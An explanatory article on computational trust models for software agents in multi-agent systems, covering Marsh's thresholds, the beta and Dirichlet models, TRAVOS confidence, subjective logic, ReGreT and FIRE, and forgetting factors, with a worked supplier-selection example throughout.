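# Computational trust models: how one AI agent estimates another's trustworthiness from past interactions

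## What does it mean for one agent to compute its trust in another?

A computational trust model is a procedure that one software agent uses to estimate how reliably another will behave. It draws on how the agent's own past dealings with the other turned out and what third parties report about theirs. The result is usually a number, called the trust score, which the agent uses when deciding whom to buy from or hand a task to. An agent here is a program that acts on someone's behalf with some freedom in how it does so. It may be a small hand-written trading program or a language-model agent, whose decisions come from a large language model. The subject developed within multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how such programs interact, and it borrows heavily from sociology and economics.

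### Why agents need to estimate each other

A company that writes every agent in a system can build them all to cooperate, and early designers more or less assumed that their agents had been built this way. Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, quotes a work from 1985 in which it is "absolutely essential" that the agents be known to be trustworthy. Marsh thought this assumption was harmless in a laboratory, where researchers mostly study cooperative behaviour. Outside the laboratory, some agents will be unreliable and a few will be malicious.

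Problems arise in open systems, which anyone's agent may enter or leave. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, point out that agents in such a system represent different stakeholders, so each is most plausibly designed to maximise its own payoff. Several agents may offer the same service at different speeds or levels of quality. A seller can ship poor goods, leave as soon as the payment arrives and come back later under another name. An agent cannot find out everything relevant about the others beforehand, because computing power, storage and bandwidth are limited.

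For example, a buyer agent needs parts and can order from three supplier agents, B, C and D, each belonging to a different firm. The buyer has logged eight past deliveries from B, seven good and one bad, and eighty from C, seventy good and ten bad. It has no record of D, which could be the best or the worst of the three. B and C have the same success rate, 87.5 per cent, but the buyer has ten times as much evidence about C.

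*Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) explains why D cannot show that it is trustworthy just by proving who it is. Cryptography, digital signatures and certificates can establish that a message came from D and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether what D delivers is any good. A central authority that punishes forbidden actions adds another layer of control, but it cannot easily judge the quality of a delivery, which depends partly on what the buyer wanted it for. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir therefore treat trust and reputation as a further, social form of control, in which agents judge their partners and stop dealing with bad ones. They regard the three approaches as complementary.

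A track record needs an identity to attach to. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) lists among the field's fundamental assumptions that a trustee has at least one identity by which others can recognise it. But an agent can have an identity without a track record, as D would if it held a valid certificate but had never delivered anything.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

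The truster is the agent that forms the estimate and may then rely on the other agent. The trustee is the agent whose future behaviour the truster estimates. Yu and colleagues note that these are roles, not fixed types. The buyer is the truster when it chooses a supplier, and C is the truster when it decides whether to ship before the buyer pays.

The buyer's log is its direct experience, the outcomes of its own past interactions with a trustee. If the buyer asks other customers about D, those customers are witnesses, and an estimate built from their reports is D's reputation. Not everyone uses "reputation" this way. Tagliaferri and Aldini describe reputation as a property that determines how a whole community perceives someone, and trust as one individual's private attitude to another. They complain that computer scientists often conflate the two. Reputation on the auction site eBay is communal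 in this sense, because the site adds up buyers' ratings and shows everyone the same total. But when agents collect reports for themselves, two buyers who ask different witnesses may end up with different reputations for the same supplier.

Trust is also different from trustworthiness, which is the trustee's actual disposition to do what it agreed to do. Trust is the truster's estimate of that disposition. Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in computer systems*, argued that most uses of the word "trust" in computer security were really statements about trustworthiness. The distinction matters when the estimate is wrong. If C's owner replaces its software with something worse, C's trustworthiness falls at once, but the buyer's trust stays the same until bad deliveries start to arrive. The opposite error occurs when a supplier has improved and its customers have not noticed.

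A bad delivery can also have different causes. B's single failure may have happened because its stock system miscounted, because it shipped cheaper parts and expected to get away with it, or because the carrier dropped the box. Inability, unwillingness and bad luck all leave the same entry in the buyer's log. Sociologists made a similar distinction before computer scientists took up the subject. Marsh reports that Bernard Barber distinguished between expecting someone to perform with technical competence and expecting them to put others' interests first where duty requires it. Results usually reveal competence eventually, but good faith is harder to check because the trustee often knows much more about its own work than the truster does.

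### A probability, or a set of beliefs?

Most numerical trust models leave out these causes. They roughly follow a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, quoted by Marsh, in which trust is "a particular level of the subjective probability" that one agent assigns to another performing some action. Gambetta adds that the truster must make this assessment before it can monitor the action, or without ever being able to, and that the action must affect what the truster does. The buyer meets both conditions because it must order before it sees the goods, and its production depends on them.

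Under this definition, trusting B means estimating the probability, between 0 and 1, that it will make its next delivery. That probability alone does not determine whether to order from B. Gambetta expected the probability people require before acting to vary with their appetite for risk and with the circumstances. For example, walking about in a trench in view of the enemy, relying on an unspoken truce, takes much more trust than most actions do.

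Treating trust as a probability appeals to programmers because an agent can learn a probability from counts, as in the beta model, and compare it across suppliers. Of the 25 models that Pinyol and Sabater-Mir classify by type, 21 are purely numerical and don't explicitly represent the beliefs behind the score.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, are the best-known critics of the probabilistic view of trust. *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998) described trust as a mental state made up of particular beliefs and goals. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) used this description to argue against the probabilistic view. In their account, an agent always trusts another with respect to a goal. The truster must believe that the trustee can do what is needed (competence) and will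 do it (disposition). It must also believe that it needs the trustee, or at least does better by relying on it (dependence). If the trustee has intentions of its own, disposition includes the beliefs that the trustee has decided to act and that it will not change its mind.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than a subjective probability, because that probability depends on beliefs about the other party and the circumstances. Without those beliefs, nobody can explain why new information should change it. They are responding to the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that talk of trust adds nothing to the analysis of commerce beyond a calculation of risk. They agree that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. As an example, they imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going to walk home with a schoolmate. He asks his son what the boy is like rather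 than how probable an assault is, and he has no use for information about the colour of the boy's car.

The beliefs also matter for what the truster does next. Castelfranchi and Falcone propose a degree of trust that is a product of three certainties:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will

The three factors measure how sure the truster is that the trustee will have the chance to act, is able to act, and will act. Suppose a buyer is certain that two suppliers both have the opportunity. One is willing but clumsy (ability 0.7, will 1) and the other is skilled but grudging (ability 1, will 0.7), so both get a trust score of 0.7. A penalty clause may well improve the grudging supplier but will do little for the clumsy one, which needs training or an easier order. If opportunity were the weak factor, because of bad roads for example, the remedy would lie outside the supplier. A buyer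 that has stored only the 0.7 cannot tell which remedy to try.

This seems right, though the title of their paper overstates their objection to numbers, since their own measure produces one. They object to discarding the parts that make up the number. One difficulty with their formula is that it treats the three certainties as independent, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that an able trustee is also good at finding and creating opportunities.

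Castelfranchi and Falcone also disagree with the strategic tradition about the scope of trust. Ramchurn and colleagues, for example, define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". Castelfranchi and Falcone had already criticized definitions of this sort, calling it arbitrary to limit trust to cases where the other party could gain by defecting. Partners with a common goal and no reason to cheat still depend on each other, and can let each other down through incompetence.

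The more practical problem for the cognitive account is that it needs more evidence than a record of outcomes provides. Seven good deliveries and one bad one let a buyer estimate how the next will go, but not B's ability and B's will separately. For that, the buyer would need to know why the bad delivery was bad. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore allow trust to draw on observation, reasoning, stereotypes and what others say, as well as on experience. Many agents have little of this information, which is probably one reason the numerical models prevailed. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues instead rebuilt trust and reputation in formal logic, arguing that a numerical representation loses important properties of both.

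### Marsh's formalisation

Marsh's thesis was the first full attempt to put trust into a form that a program could run, and it does not fit neatly on either side. Like Gambetta's paper, it represents trust as a number, but it keeps competence separate and makes the decision depend on more than the score. Marsh found Gambetta's paper only partway through the work and was struck by the similarities.

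Marsh's model has three quantities. Basic trust is an agent's general disposition to trust, formed by all its past experiences. The buyer has only this to use in judging D. General trust is the agent's trust in one particular agent. Situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular job. For example, Marsh would trust a brother to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane. All three range from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excludes +1 because it would mean blind trust, where an agent no longer considers the evidence.

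Zero can mean that the truster has never met the other agent, or that good and bad experiences have cancelled out, so it is different from distrust. This is sensible up to a point, but a stranger like D gets the same number as a supplier with a long, mixed record.

To decide, the truster computes

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

and cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

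threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

Say the buyer puts its general trust in B at 0.75, the utility of an order at 0.8 and its importance at 0.5. Situational trust is then 0.3. With a perceived risk of 0.4 and a perceived competence of 0.85, the threshold is 0.125, so the buyer orders. If the perceived risk increases to 1, the threshold rises to 0.3125 and the buyer declines, although its opinion of B has not changed.

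The formulas give implausible results in some cases, many of which Marsh tabulates. Because two negatives multiply to a positive, a truster that completely distrusts an agent has high situational trust in it when a deal has strongly negative utility. The threshold becomes infinite when distrust exactly offsets competence. If distrust is larger, the threshold is negative and the truster cooperates too readily. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it has no effect on the decision whenever it is above zero, which Marsh almost certainly did not intend.

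Later models mostly replaced this arithmetic with probability theory, but Marsh had some doubts about that too. In the textbook *Trust Systems*, Marsh (2021, "Can We See It?") concludes that trust "isn't a probabilistic notion". There may be a probability that someone will do something, Marsh argues, but people in a trusting relationship do not flip a coin before every move.

### From one outcome to the next decision

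Models that learn from experience follow much the same loop, whichever definition of trust they use. The buyer observes an outcome, such as a delivery from B, and scores it, in the simplest case as good or bad. It updates its estimate of B and may exchange reports with other buyers. Then it decides where to place the next order, which produces another outcome. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir describe a similar cycle of recording, rating, storing, recalling and adapting, which comes from an earlier survey by Balke and colleagues.

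Each step involves a choice. Many models record an interaction only as a success or a failure, so a delivery that arrives complete but two days late has to be counted as one or the other. Many also assume that the truster knows immediately how an interaction turned out, but a part may work at first and break after six months. A good record in one line of business may be weak evidence of trustworthiness in another. Yu and colleagues give the example of a trustee that repairs computers well and also sells T-shirts.

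Yu and colleagues divide trusting into evaluation, where the truster works out the scores, and decision, where it acts on them. They found that most of the papers published between 2002 and 2012 dealt with evaluation. In most models, the truster decided simply by picking the trustee with the highest reputation. That rule also determines what evidence the truster will collect, since a supplier that gets no orders adds nothing to its record. If the buyer follows the rule and initially rates D below B and C, it may keep ordering from B and C indefinitely and learn nothing about D.

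## How does an agent turn a record of past dealings into a score?

The success rate, the share of past dealings that went well, is a poor score when the record is short. A supplier with a single good delivery has a perfect rate and would outrank C, which has made seventy good deliveries out of eighty. D has no past deliveries, so its rate would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Many probabilistic trust models address both problems with the beta distribution, a standard tool for estimating an unknown probability from counts. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, built a scoring scheme on it because they found most existing schemes "intuitive and ad hoc".

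### The beta model

The model treats each supplier like a weighted coin. Supplier B has a fixed probability p of making a good delivery, but the buyer does not know p. The buyer spreads its belief over all the values from 0 to 1 rather than guessing a single one. The height of a curve shows the density of belief at each value, and the total area under the curve is 1.

The buyer starts with a prior, its assumption about p before it has seen any evidence. The usual choice is the uniform prior, which makes every value of p equally likely, so the curve is a flat line at height 1. The choice of prior matters most for suppliers like D.

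Next comes the evidence. If the probability of a good delivery were p, the chance of seeing a particular sequence of r good and s bad deliveries would be

p^r × (1 − p)^s

For B, the likelihood is p^7 × (1 − p), which is about 0.048 if p is 0.9 and 0.004 if p is 0.5. B's record is therefore about twelve times as likely if p is 0.9 as if it is 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the buyer multiplies its prior by the likelihood at every value of p, then rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1. The result is the posterior, which in this case is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The buyer's posterior is Beta(8, 2) for B, Beta(71, 11) for C, and Beta(1, 1) for D, which is the flat prior the buyer started with.

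The trust score is the mean of the posterior:

trust score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

B scores 8/10 = 0.80, C scores 71/82 = 0.87 and D scores 1/2 = 0.50. If the model's assumptions hold, the score is also the probability that the next delivery will be good. Jøsang and Ismail illustrate their curve with the same record as B's, seven good outcomes and one bad. They mistakenly describe 0.8 as the most likely value, but it is the mean. The curve peaks at 7/8, the plain success rate, and the mean is lower because the curve has a long tail on the left.

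B and C have the same success rate, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from the prior. The formula has the same effect as adding one imaginary good delivery and one imaginary bad one to every record. These two make up a fifth of B's total of ten but only a small part of C's. The prior pulls every score towards 0.5, with more effect on short records. That makes the score cautious when a supplier is good, but too generous when a supplier is bad. For example, a supplier with one good delivery and seven bad ones scores 0.20, while one with ten good and seventy bad has the same success rate but scores 0.13.

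Updating a score takes little computation, because the buyer just keeps two counters per supplier and adds 1 to one of them after each delivery. Another bad delivery would lower B's score from 0.80 to 0.73, but C's only from 0.866 to 0.855. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the score. This makes the method easier to program, but it is a problem when a supplier has changed, because old deliveries count as much as recent ones.

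The counters need not hold whole numbers either. Jøsang and Ismail let a buyer report a partly satisfactory deal as a pair, such as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad. As people may find pairs confusing, a buyer can instead give one rating v between −1 and 1, along with a weight w for the size of the deal, and the system converts them:

r = w × (1 + v) ÷ 2 and s = w × (1 − v) ÷ 2

With a weight of w = 1, a rating of 0.5 adds 0.75 to the good count and 0.25 to the bad one. Giving an expensive order a larger w makes it count for more than a trivial one.

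### How firm is the score?

Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, compare an agent that has produced one good outcome in two interactions with another that has produced 100 in 200. The beta score is 0.5 for both, and also for D, which has no past interactions, so the score is as ambiguous as the zero in Marsh's model. The buyer therefore also needs a confidence value, which measures how firmly the evidence supports the score.

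The posterior curve already holds this information, since B's curve is broad and C's is narrow. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for agents that form temporary business partnerships, reduces it to one number, the truster's confidence. The truster picks an acceptable margin of error, ε, and its confidence is the posterior probability that the true p lies within ε of the trust score.

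If the buyer chooses ε = 0.1, it needs the area under Beta(8, 2) between 0.7 and 0.9 for B. The area to the left of any point x is 9x^8 − 8x^9, which is 0.775 at 0.9 and 0.196 at 0.7. The difference is 0.58, so there is a 42 per cent chance that B's real success probability differs from its score by more than 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.99 for C and 0.20 for D, because a fifth of the area under D's flat line lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

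These figures depend heavily on ε. If the buyer halves the margin to 0.05, its confidence drops to 0.30 for B, 0.82 for C and 0.10 for D. So a confidence of 0.8 means little to another agent that does not know the margin. A stranger gets a confidence of 2ε, though zero might seem more natural. TRAVOS mainly uses confidence internally, to decide whether the truster has enough experience of its own or should ask witnesses.

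Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, do without the margin. They start from the flat line, which represents complete ignorance, and measure how far the evidence has pushed the curve away from it. If f(p) is the height of the posterior curve at p, then

certainty = ½ × ∫ |f(p) − 1| dp, taken from 0 to 1

The total area under the curve is always 1, so any area gained above the line in one place must be lost below it elsewhere. The formula multiplies by ½ to avoid counting the same shift twice. The certainty is 0 for D, 0.54 for B and 0.81 for C.

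Wang and Singh wanted certainty to rise as evidence accumulates in a fixed ratio of good to bad, and to fall as a fixed amount of evidence becomes more conflicting. They prove that their measure does both. With four outcomes, certainty is 0.54 if all four agree, 0.35 if they split three to one and 0.29 if they split evenly. B's eight outcomes, one of which went against the rest, give about as much certainty as four unanimous ones. New evidence can also make a truster less certain. In one of their examples, an agent's certainty rises as it sees ten bad outcomes in a row, then falls as it sees ten good ones.

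Wang and Singh write that Teacy and colleagues "do not formalize certainty". That criticism seems harsh, because the TRAVOS measure is a well-defined probability and it also falls when outcomes conflict. With ε = 0.1, four good outcomes out of four give a confidence of 0.50, and two out of four give 0.37. The practical advantage of Wang and Singh's measure is that it doesn't require choosing ε.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

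Audun Jøsang had earlier found a way to carry the score and its firmness in a single object. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, called this object an opinion, and the rules for calculating with opinions subjective logic. An opinion consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b) that the trustee will perform, disbelief (d), and uncertainty (u), the share that the evidence has not yet committed either way. Evidence counts convert directly into an opinion. If n is the number of outcomes plus the two imaginary ones from the beta model's prior, so that n = r + s + 2, then

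b = r ÷ n, d = s ÷ n and u = 2 ÷ n

The buyer's opinion of B is (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). Its opinion of D is (0, 0, 1), pure uncertainty, which is clearly different from its opinion of a supplier with 100 good deliveries and 100 bad ones, (0.495, 0.495, 0.01).

To get back to a single probability, the truster divides the uncertain share according to a base rate a, the probability it would assume without any evidence:

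probability = b + a × u

With a = 0.5, B comes to 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.80, the same as its beta score. The base rate need not be 0.5. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives an example with the opinion (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and a base rate of 0.9, which comes to 0.76. The truster can also recover the counts from an opinion, since r = 2b ÷ u and s = 2d ÷ u. Having both forms is useful when agents share what they know, because they can pool evidence by adding counts and can more easily discount a doubtful report as an opinion.

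| Supplier | Trust score | TRAVOS confidence (ε = 0.1) | Wang and Singh's certainty | Jøsang's opinion (b, d, u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (7 good, 1 bad) | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) |
| C (70 good, 10 bad) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.81 | (0.85, 0.12, 0.02) |
| D (no record) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |

In Jøsang's mapping, uncertainty depends only on the number of outcomes. Eight outcomes give u = 0.20 whether they split seven to one or four to four. Wang and Singh regard this as a mistake. They keep the triple but replace Jøsang's certainty with their own measure, which they divide between belief and disbelief in proportion to the good and bad counts. B's opinion then becomes roughly (0.47, 0.07, 0.46), with much more uncertainty than before.

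Wang and Singh tested the change on ratings of five sellers of *Slumdog Millionaire* soundtracks on Amazon Marketplace, predicting each rating from the seller's earlier ones. Their version had the smallest average error for all five sellers. For the first seller, the error was 0.388 on the five-point scale, against 0.473 for Amazon's running average and 0.557 for an older mapping of Jøsang's. This is weak evidence against Jøsang, because Wang and Singh used belief alone as the prediction, whereas subjective logic predicts with b + a × u. As they point out, marketplace ratings are also overwhelmingly positive, so the data contain little of the conflict that their measure was meant to handle.

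There is a case for separating doubt that comes from too little evidence from doubt that comes from conflicting evidence. A buyer that has seen 100 good deliveries and 100 bad ones from a supplier has strong evidence that the supplier fails about half the time. More observation would not help much, but it would help a lot with a supplier the buyer has rarely dealt with. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) calls a lack of evidence vacuity and conflict within the evidence dissonance. An agent deciding whether to gather more information mostly needs to know the vacuity.

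### More than good or bad

The beta model allows only two outcomes, but deliveries often have more. Fractional counts help a little, but they lose information. Ten half-satisfactory deliveries produce the same counts, five good and five bad, as five perfect deliveries and five useless ones. A factory that can work with mediocre parts but has to stop for useless ones would want to tell these two suppliers apart.

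Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, replace the beta distribution with its generalisation to any number of outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution. The truster keeps one counter for each of k rating levels and estimates a probability for each:

probability of level i = (count for level i + W × base rate of level i) ÷ (total count + W)

By default, each of the k levels has a base rate of 1/k, and W is 2. With two levels, this gives the beta score. With five levels, a supplier with ten middling ratings gets a probability of 0.87 for the middle level, while a supplier with five ratings at the bottom and five at the top gets 0.45 for each extreme. If the buyer reduced the five probabilities to a single average score, both suppliers would get 0.5, so it has to keep all five to tell the suppliers apart.

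W sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh the base rates. A uniform prior over k levels would require W = k. Jøsang and Haller avoid this because, with 100 possible levels, an agent could see the same level 100 times in a row and still give it a probability of only about 0.5. With W = 2, that probability would be 0.98.

With the default base rates, B's score can change when the buyer divides the same record into more levels. Suppose the buyer decides that one of B's seven good deliveries was really two days late, and sorts the record into six on time, one late and one bad. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Those for on time and late add up to 0.83, though the same deliveries gave B a score of 0.80 when the buyer called them all good. The score rises because two of the three levels are now acceptable, rather than one of two, which makes the default prior more favourable. A designer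 can prevent this by setting the base rates by hand. The Dirichlet model also ignores the order of the levels, so a run of "good" ratings does not make "excellent" any more likely than "terrible".

### Weighted averages built by hand

Other designers first decided how a score should behave, then wrote formulas to produce that behavior. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* records each deal as a comparison between what the buyer was promised or expected and what it got. In their example, a buyer agrees to pay 2000 for goods due on 10 February and expects quality A. The price is as agreed, but the goods arrive on 15 February and are of quality C. The buyer rates each aspect from −1 to 1 according to how much it minds. It might give the delay −0.5, while a buyer in no hurry might rate the same delay close to 0.

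ReGreT then takes a weighted mean of the ratings for each aspect, with more weight on recent ones. To judge a seller overall, it combines the aspects using weights the buyer chooses, for example 20 per cent for delivery date, 20 per cent for price and 60 per cent for quality. A pair of counters could not easily represent this. Buyers who care about quality and buyers who care about speed can compute different scores from the same deliveries, and each can explain a low score by naming the aspect that caused it.

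ReGreT also has a reliability measure with two ingredients, the number of ratings and how much they vary. Sabater, in a later monograph on the system, multiplies the two:

reliability = number factor × (1 − average deviation from the mean)

The number factor rises from 0 to 1 as the record grows, and stays at 1 once the record reaches the "intimate level of interactions". The designer has to choose this level, and the choice can greatly affect a score's reliability. Suppose the buyer rates every good delivery 1 and every bad one −1 and, for simplicity, weights them equally. If the intimate level is 10, B's score has a reliability of 0.53 and C's has 0.56, even though C's record is far longer. Raising the level to 80 lowers B's reliability to 0.09 but leaves C's at 0.56.

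C's reliability cannot rise above 0.56 while it keeps succeeding 87.5 per cent of the time, because the deviation does not shrink as the record grows. TRAVOS's confidence in C would approach 1. ReGreT's second ingredient measures how erratic the supplier is, whereas TRAVOS measures how well the truster knows the supplier's success rate. Both are worth knowing, but a truster that sees only ReGreT's product cannot tell whether low reliability comes from a short record or an erratic supplier.

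FIRE, a model that combines four sources of trust information, borrows its direct-experience component from ReGreT. In *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) kept ReGreT's weighted mean but changed the weights, which they said did not really reflect how recent a rating was. Sabater and Sierra suggest a simple weighting proportional to the clock time at which the truster recorded the rating, so the weights depend on when the clock started. If B made its eight deliveries on days 1 to 8 and only the last was bad, its score is 0.56 on the scale from −1 to 1. If the buyer's clock had started a thousand days earlier, the same deliveries would fall on days 1001 to 1008, the weights would be nearly equal and the score would be 0.75.

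FIRE's weights depend only on a rating's age:

weight = e^(−age ÷ λ)

The designer picks λ to suit the application. If a five-day-old rating should count half as much as a new one, λ is about 7.2 days. FIRE's reliability measure again multiplies a term for the amount of evidence by a term for its consistency. The amount term is 1 − e^(−γ × total weight), where γ is another constant the designer sets.

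The two camps criticise each other's methods. Wang and Singh say that ReGreT's formulas have an intuitive justification but no mathematical one. Huynh and colleagues say that classing every outcome as either good or bad, as TRAVOS does, is too limited for many applications, and Teacy and colleagues concede that it is a simplification. The Dirichlet model addresses part of this objection, but it does not by itself provide a way to weigh price against quality.

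The beta score is close to a plain average of the ratings. On a scale from −1 to 1, it becomes (r − s) ÷ (r + s + 2), which is the average after adding two imaginary ratings, a 1 and a −1. On its original scale from 0 to 1, it estimates the probability of a good delivery. A buyer can therefore check whether suppliers that score 0.8 deliver about 80 per cent of the time, and can multiply the score by what a good delivery is worth. A FIRE score of 0.6 is an expected rating, so its meaning depends on how the ratings are assigned. However, the designer of a weighted average can include whatever seems to matter without having to find a probability distribution for it. For an agent with one kind of order and a clear test of success, the beta model seems the better choice because it has fewer constants to get wrong.

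### What the record has to be like

How reliable the beta score is depends on how well four assumptions about the record hold, and most of them also apply to the weighted averages.

First, the success probability must be fixed. Wang and colleagues assume that an agent does not adjust its behaviour to incentives or treat some partners better than others. This is reasonable for some services, such as Wang and Singh's example of an airline, whose treatment of coach passengers depends on its aircraft, lounges and staff training, none of which changes quickly. It is less reasonable for a supplier that can replace its software in an afternoon. If all ten of C's failures came in its first forty orders and the last forty all succeeded, a score of 0.87 is probably too low. Designers usually address this by giving older evidence less weight.

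Second, the outcomes must be independent once p is known, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. Suppose C's ten bad deliveries all happened in the same week because its warehouse flooded. The model counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence against C, though they all had one cause. Counting the flood as a single failure would give C a score of 71/73, or 0.97. Neither score is clearly right, because the right score depends on how often the warehouse floods, and the buyer has seen only one flood. The 0.99 confidence in C's original score is too high.

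Third, the truster must be able to tell a good outcome from a bad one. In TRAVOS the truster alone decides whether the trustee met its obligations, and Teacy and colleagues note that the two parties may see the same deal differently. Honest disagreement does little harm if the truster only wants to predict its own satisfaction. Undetected failures do more harm because they inflate the score. If a fifth of a supplier's parts are defective and the buyer's inspection catches half of the defective ones, the score will settle at 0.90 when it should be 0.80. More deliveries will make the buyer more confident in that score without correcting it.

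Fourth, the tasks must be comparable. Teacy and colleagues assume that all the interactions in a record took place under similar obligations, and they advise assessing a trustee separately for different obligations. This advice is easy to ignore because the same arithmetic can be done on a mixed record. Suppose the buyer orders standard bolts, which are easy to make, and custom castings, which are hard to make. It has mostly bought bolts from C and castings from B. The table shows the good deliveries for each, with the beta score in brackets.

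| Supplier | Standard bolts | Custom castings | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 of 2 (0.75) | 5 of 6 (0.75) | 7 of 8 (0.80) |
| C | 59 of 60 (0.97) | 11 of 20 (0.55) | 70 of 80 (0.87) |

A buyer that needs a casting and looks only at the last column will choose C, which has failed on nearly half of its castings. The confidence measure makes this worse, because it gives a 99 per cent probability that C's success rate is between 0.77 and 0.97, while the best estimate for castings is 0.55. C's score is high because it got the easy orders, not because it was dishonest.

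Separate records fix this, but each one holds fewer orders. B's record on castings contains only six, and the buyer's confidence in the score based on them, with ε = 0.1, is 0.48. If the buyer kept a separate record for every shape of casting, most would hold one order or none.

Jøsang and Ismail allow orders to be weighted by value, but this doesn't replace separate scores for castings and bolts. If a casting counts ten times as much as a box of bolts because it is worth ten times as much, B's pooled score becomes 0.83 and C's becomes 0.65. That ranking is right for castings but, on the evidence so far, wrong for bolts. The weighting also makes B's eight deliveries count as sixty-two, so every measure of confidence comes out too high.

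## How should the score change when the other agent's behaviour changes?

The beta score assumes that a trustee's success probability never changes, and it reacts slowly when that assumption fails. Suppose a supplier makes 100 good deliveries, then changes owners and makes only bad ones. Its score is 101/102, or 0.99, when the ownership changes. After s bad deliveries the score is 101 ÷ (102 + s), which falls below 0.5 only when s reaches 101. A buyer relying on this score therefore takes longest to stop trusting the suppliers with the longest good records.

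### The forgetting factor

The usual remedy is to let old evidence fade. Jøsang and Ismail use a scheme from Jøsang's 1998 doctoral thesis. Each time a new outcome arrives, the truster multiplies both of its counts by a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, and then adds the new outcome:

r ← λ × r + new good evidence and s ← λ × s + new bad evidence

The latest outcome has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. The buyer still needs only two counters per supplier. If λ = 1, all outcomes count equally, and if λ = 0, only the last delivery counts.

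Because the weights shrink geometrically, the total evidence cannot grow without limit. It settles at

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

which is 10 when λ = 0.9. After a long run of good deliveries, r is therefore 10 and s is 0, for a score of 11/12 = 0.917. No record, however long, can score higher. If the supplier then turns wholly bad, k failures reduce r to 10 × 0.9^k while the total stays at 10. The score drops below 0.5 once 0.9^k is below a half, which takes 7 failures instead of 101.

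A smaller λ makes the score react faster but also makes it less certain. The last column of the table shows this for a supplier whose true success rate stays at 87.5 per cent.

| λ | Total evidence | Highest possible score | Failures in a row to fall below 0.5, after a long perfect record | Score of a steady 87.5 per cent supplier (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 69 | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
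| 0.9 | 10 | 0.92 | 7 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.73 ± 0.09 |

With λ = 0.7, this steady supplier's score swings with its last few deliveries. The score is also too low on average, because the prior's two imaginary deliveries never fade while the real ones do.

Forgetting makes the score depend on the order of deliveries. With λ = 0.9, C's score changes from 0.87 to about 0.91 if all ten of its failures came in its first forty deliveries, and to 0.37 if they were its last ten. C also loses most of its advantage over B in the amount of evidence, because its eighty deliveries now count as 10 and B's eight count as 5.7.

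Forgetting also makes an honest supplier's score drop more after an occasional failure. With λ = 0.9, one failure lowers the score from 0.917 to 0.833, and the supplier needs 16 good deliveries in a row to get back above 0.90. Without forgetting, a supplier with 100 successes would lose only about 0.01. But forgetting makes it much easier to recover from a bad past. A supplier with 100 failures needs 19 good deliveries to reach 0.80 with λ = 0.9, and 403 without forgetting. This helps suppliers that have improved, but also those that plan to cheat again.

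The forgetting factor discounts a rating by how many interactions have followed it, so ratings keep their weight while the buyer orders nothing. Huynh and colleagues' FIRE model instead discounts ratings by how long ago they were made, so if the buyer stops ordering from B for two months, all of B's ratings lose weight at the same rate. FIRE's score is a weighted mean, so it stays the same, but its reliability measure falls. This seems right, since the buyer has learned nothing bad about B but knows less about how B behaves now.

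An interaction's age is only a rough guide to its relevance. *Reputation assessment* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2018) points out that an old interaction in the same context can be more relevant than a recent one in a different context. For example, C's castings from last spring are probably a better guide to its next casting than yesterday's bolts are.

### When does forgetting help?

There is little guidance on choosing λ. One proposal sets it to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of interactions over which the trustee's behaviour stays the same, but gives no way to estimate m. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, worked out how large an error each choice produces. They also say a score with λ = 0.9 is no more certain than an ordinary beta score based on eight observations, though their formula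 gives ten.

In their analysis, the trustee switches at random between several behavioural states, each with its own success probability. Their main example has four states, with success probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. After each interaction the trustee stays in its current state with a fixed probability, which they call its stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. They measure error as the average squared difference, after a long history, between the truster's score and the trustee's true chance of succeeding next time.

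When stability is below 0.5, the best policy is to forget nothing. The trustee has probably already left the state that produced its latest outcome, so its long-run average predicts the next outcome better than its recent behaviour does. Forgetting nothing is also best for a trustee that never changes state. Forgetting helps when the trustee changes state occasionally. The formula gives a best λ of about 0.6 for a trustee that changes state once in ten interactions on average, 0.87 for once in a hundred, and 0.95 for once in a thousand.

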